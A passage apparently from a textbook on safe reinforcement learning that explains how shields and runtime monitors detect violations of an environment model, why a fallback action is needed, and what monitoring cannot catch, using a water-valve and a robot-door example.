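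The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues already contains what such a monitor needs. When its designers solve the game, they count every run in which the environment violates the model as a win for the controller, so the shield allows all actions after a violation. The designer therefore has to add a fallback. Könighofer and colleagues suggest a fixed action, such as braking or landing, or the action that is safest according to the model.

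A fallback helps only if the first unexpected move leaves time to react. Suppose the valve opens at 50 litres and the water rises by 5 litres per second. The monitor detects the error after one second, and the system can wait the full three seconds before closing the valve. If the valve opens at 92 litres, the level is 97 when the monitor detects the error and would be 102 a second later, so the fallback has to close the valve at once and break the rule about wear. In the door game, if the designer left out the "shut" move, the monitor detects the error just as the door traps the robot, which leaves no time to react.

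Some errors never show up as a forbidden step. A monitor can't report a pedestrian whom the sensors miss. It also can't refute an assumption such as "the door eventually opens", because the door might still open later. When the model gives probabilities, a single event rarely contradicts it. If the model has the door shutting on one crossing in 200, the chance of it shutting at least twice in the first ten crossings is only about 0.1%. Two shut doors would therefore be strong evidence against the model, but two robots would already have been trapped.
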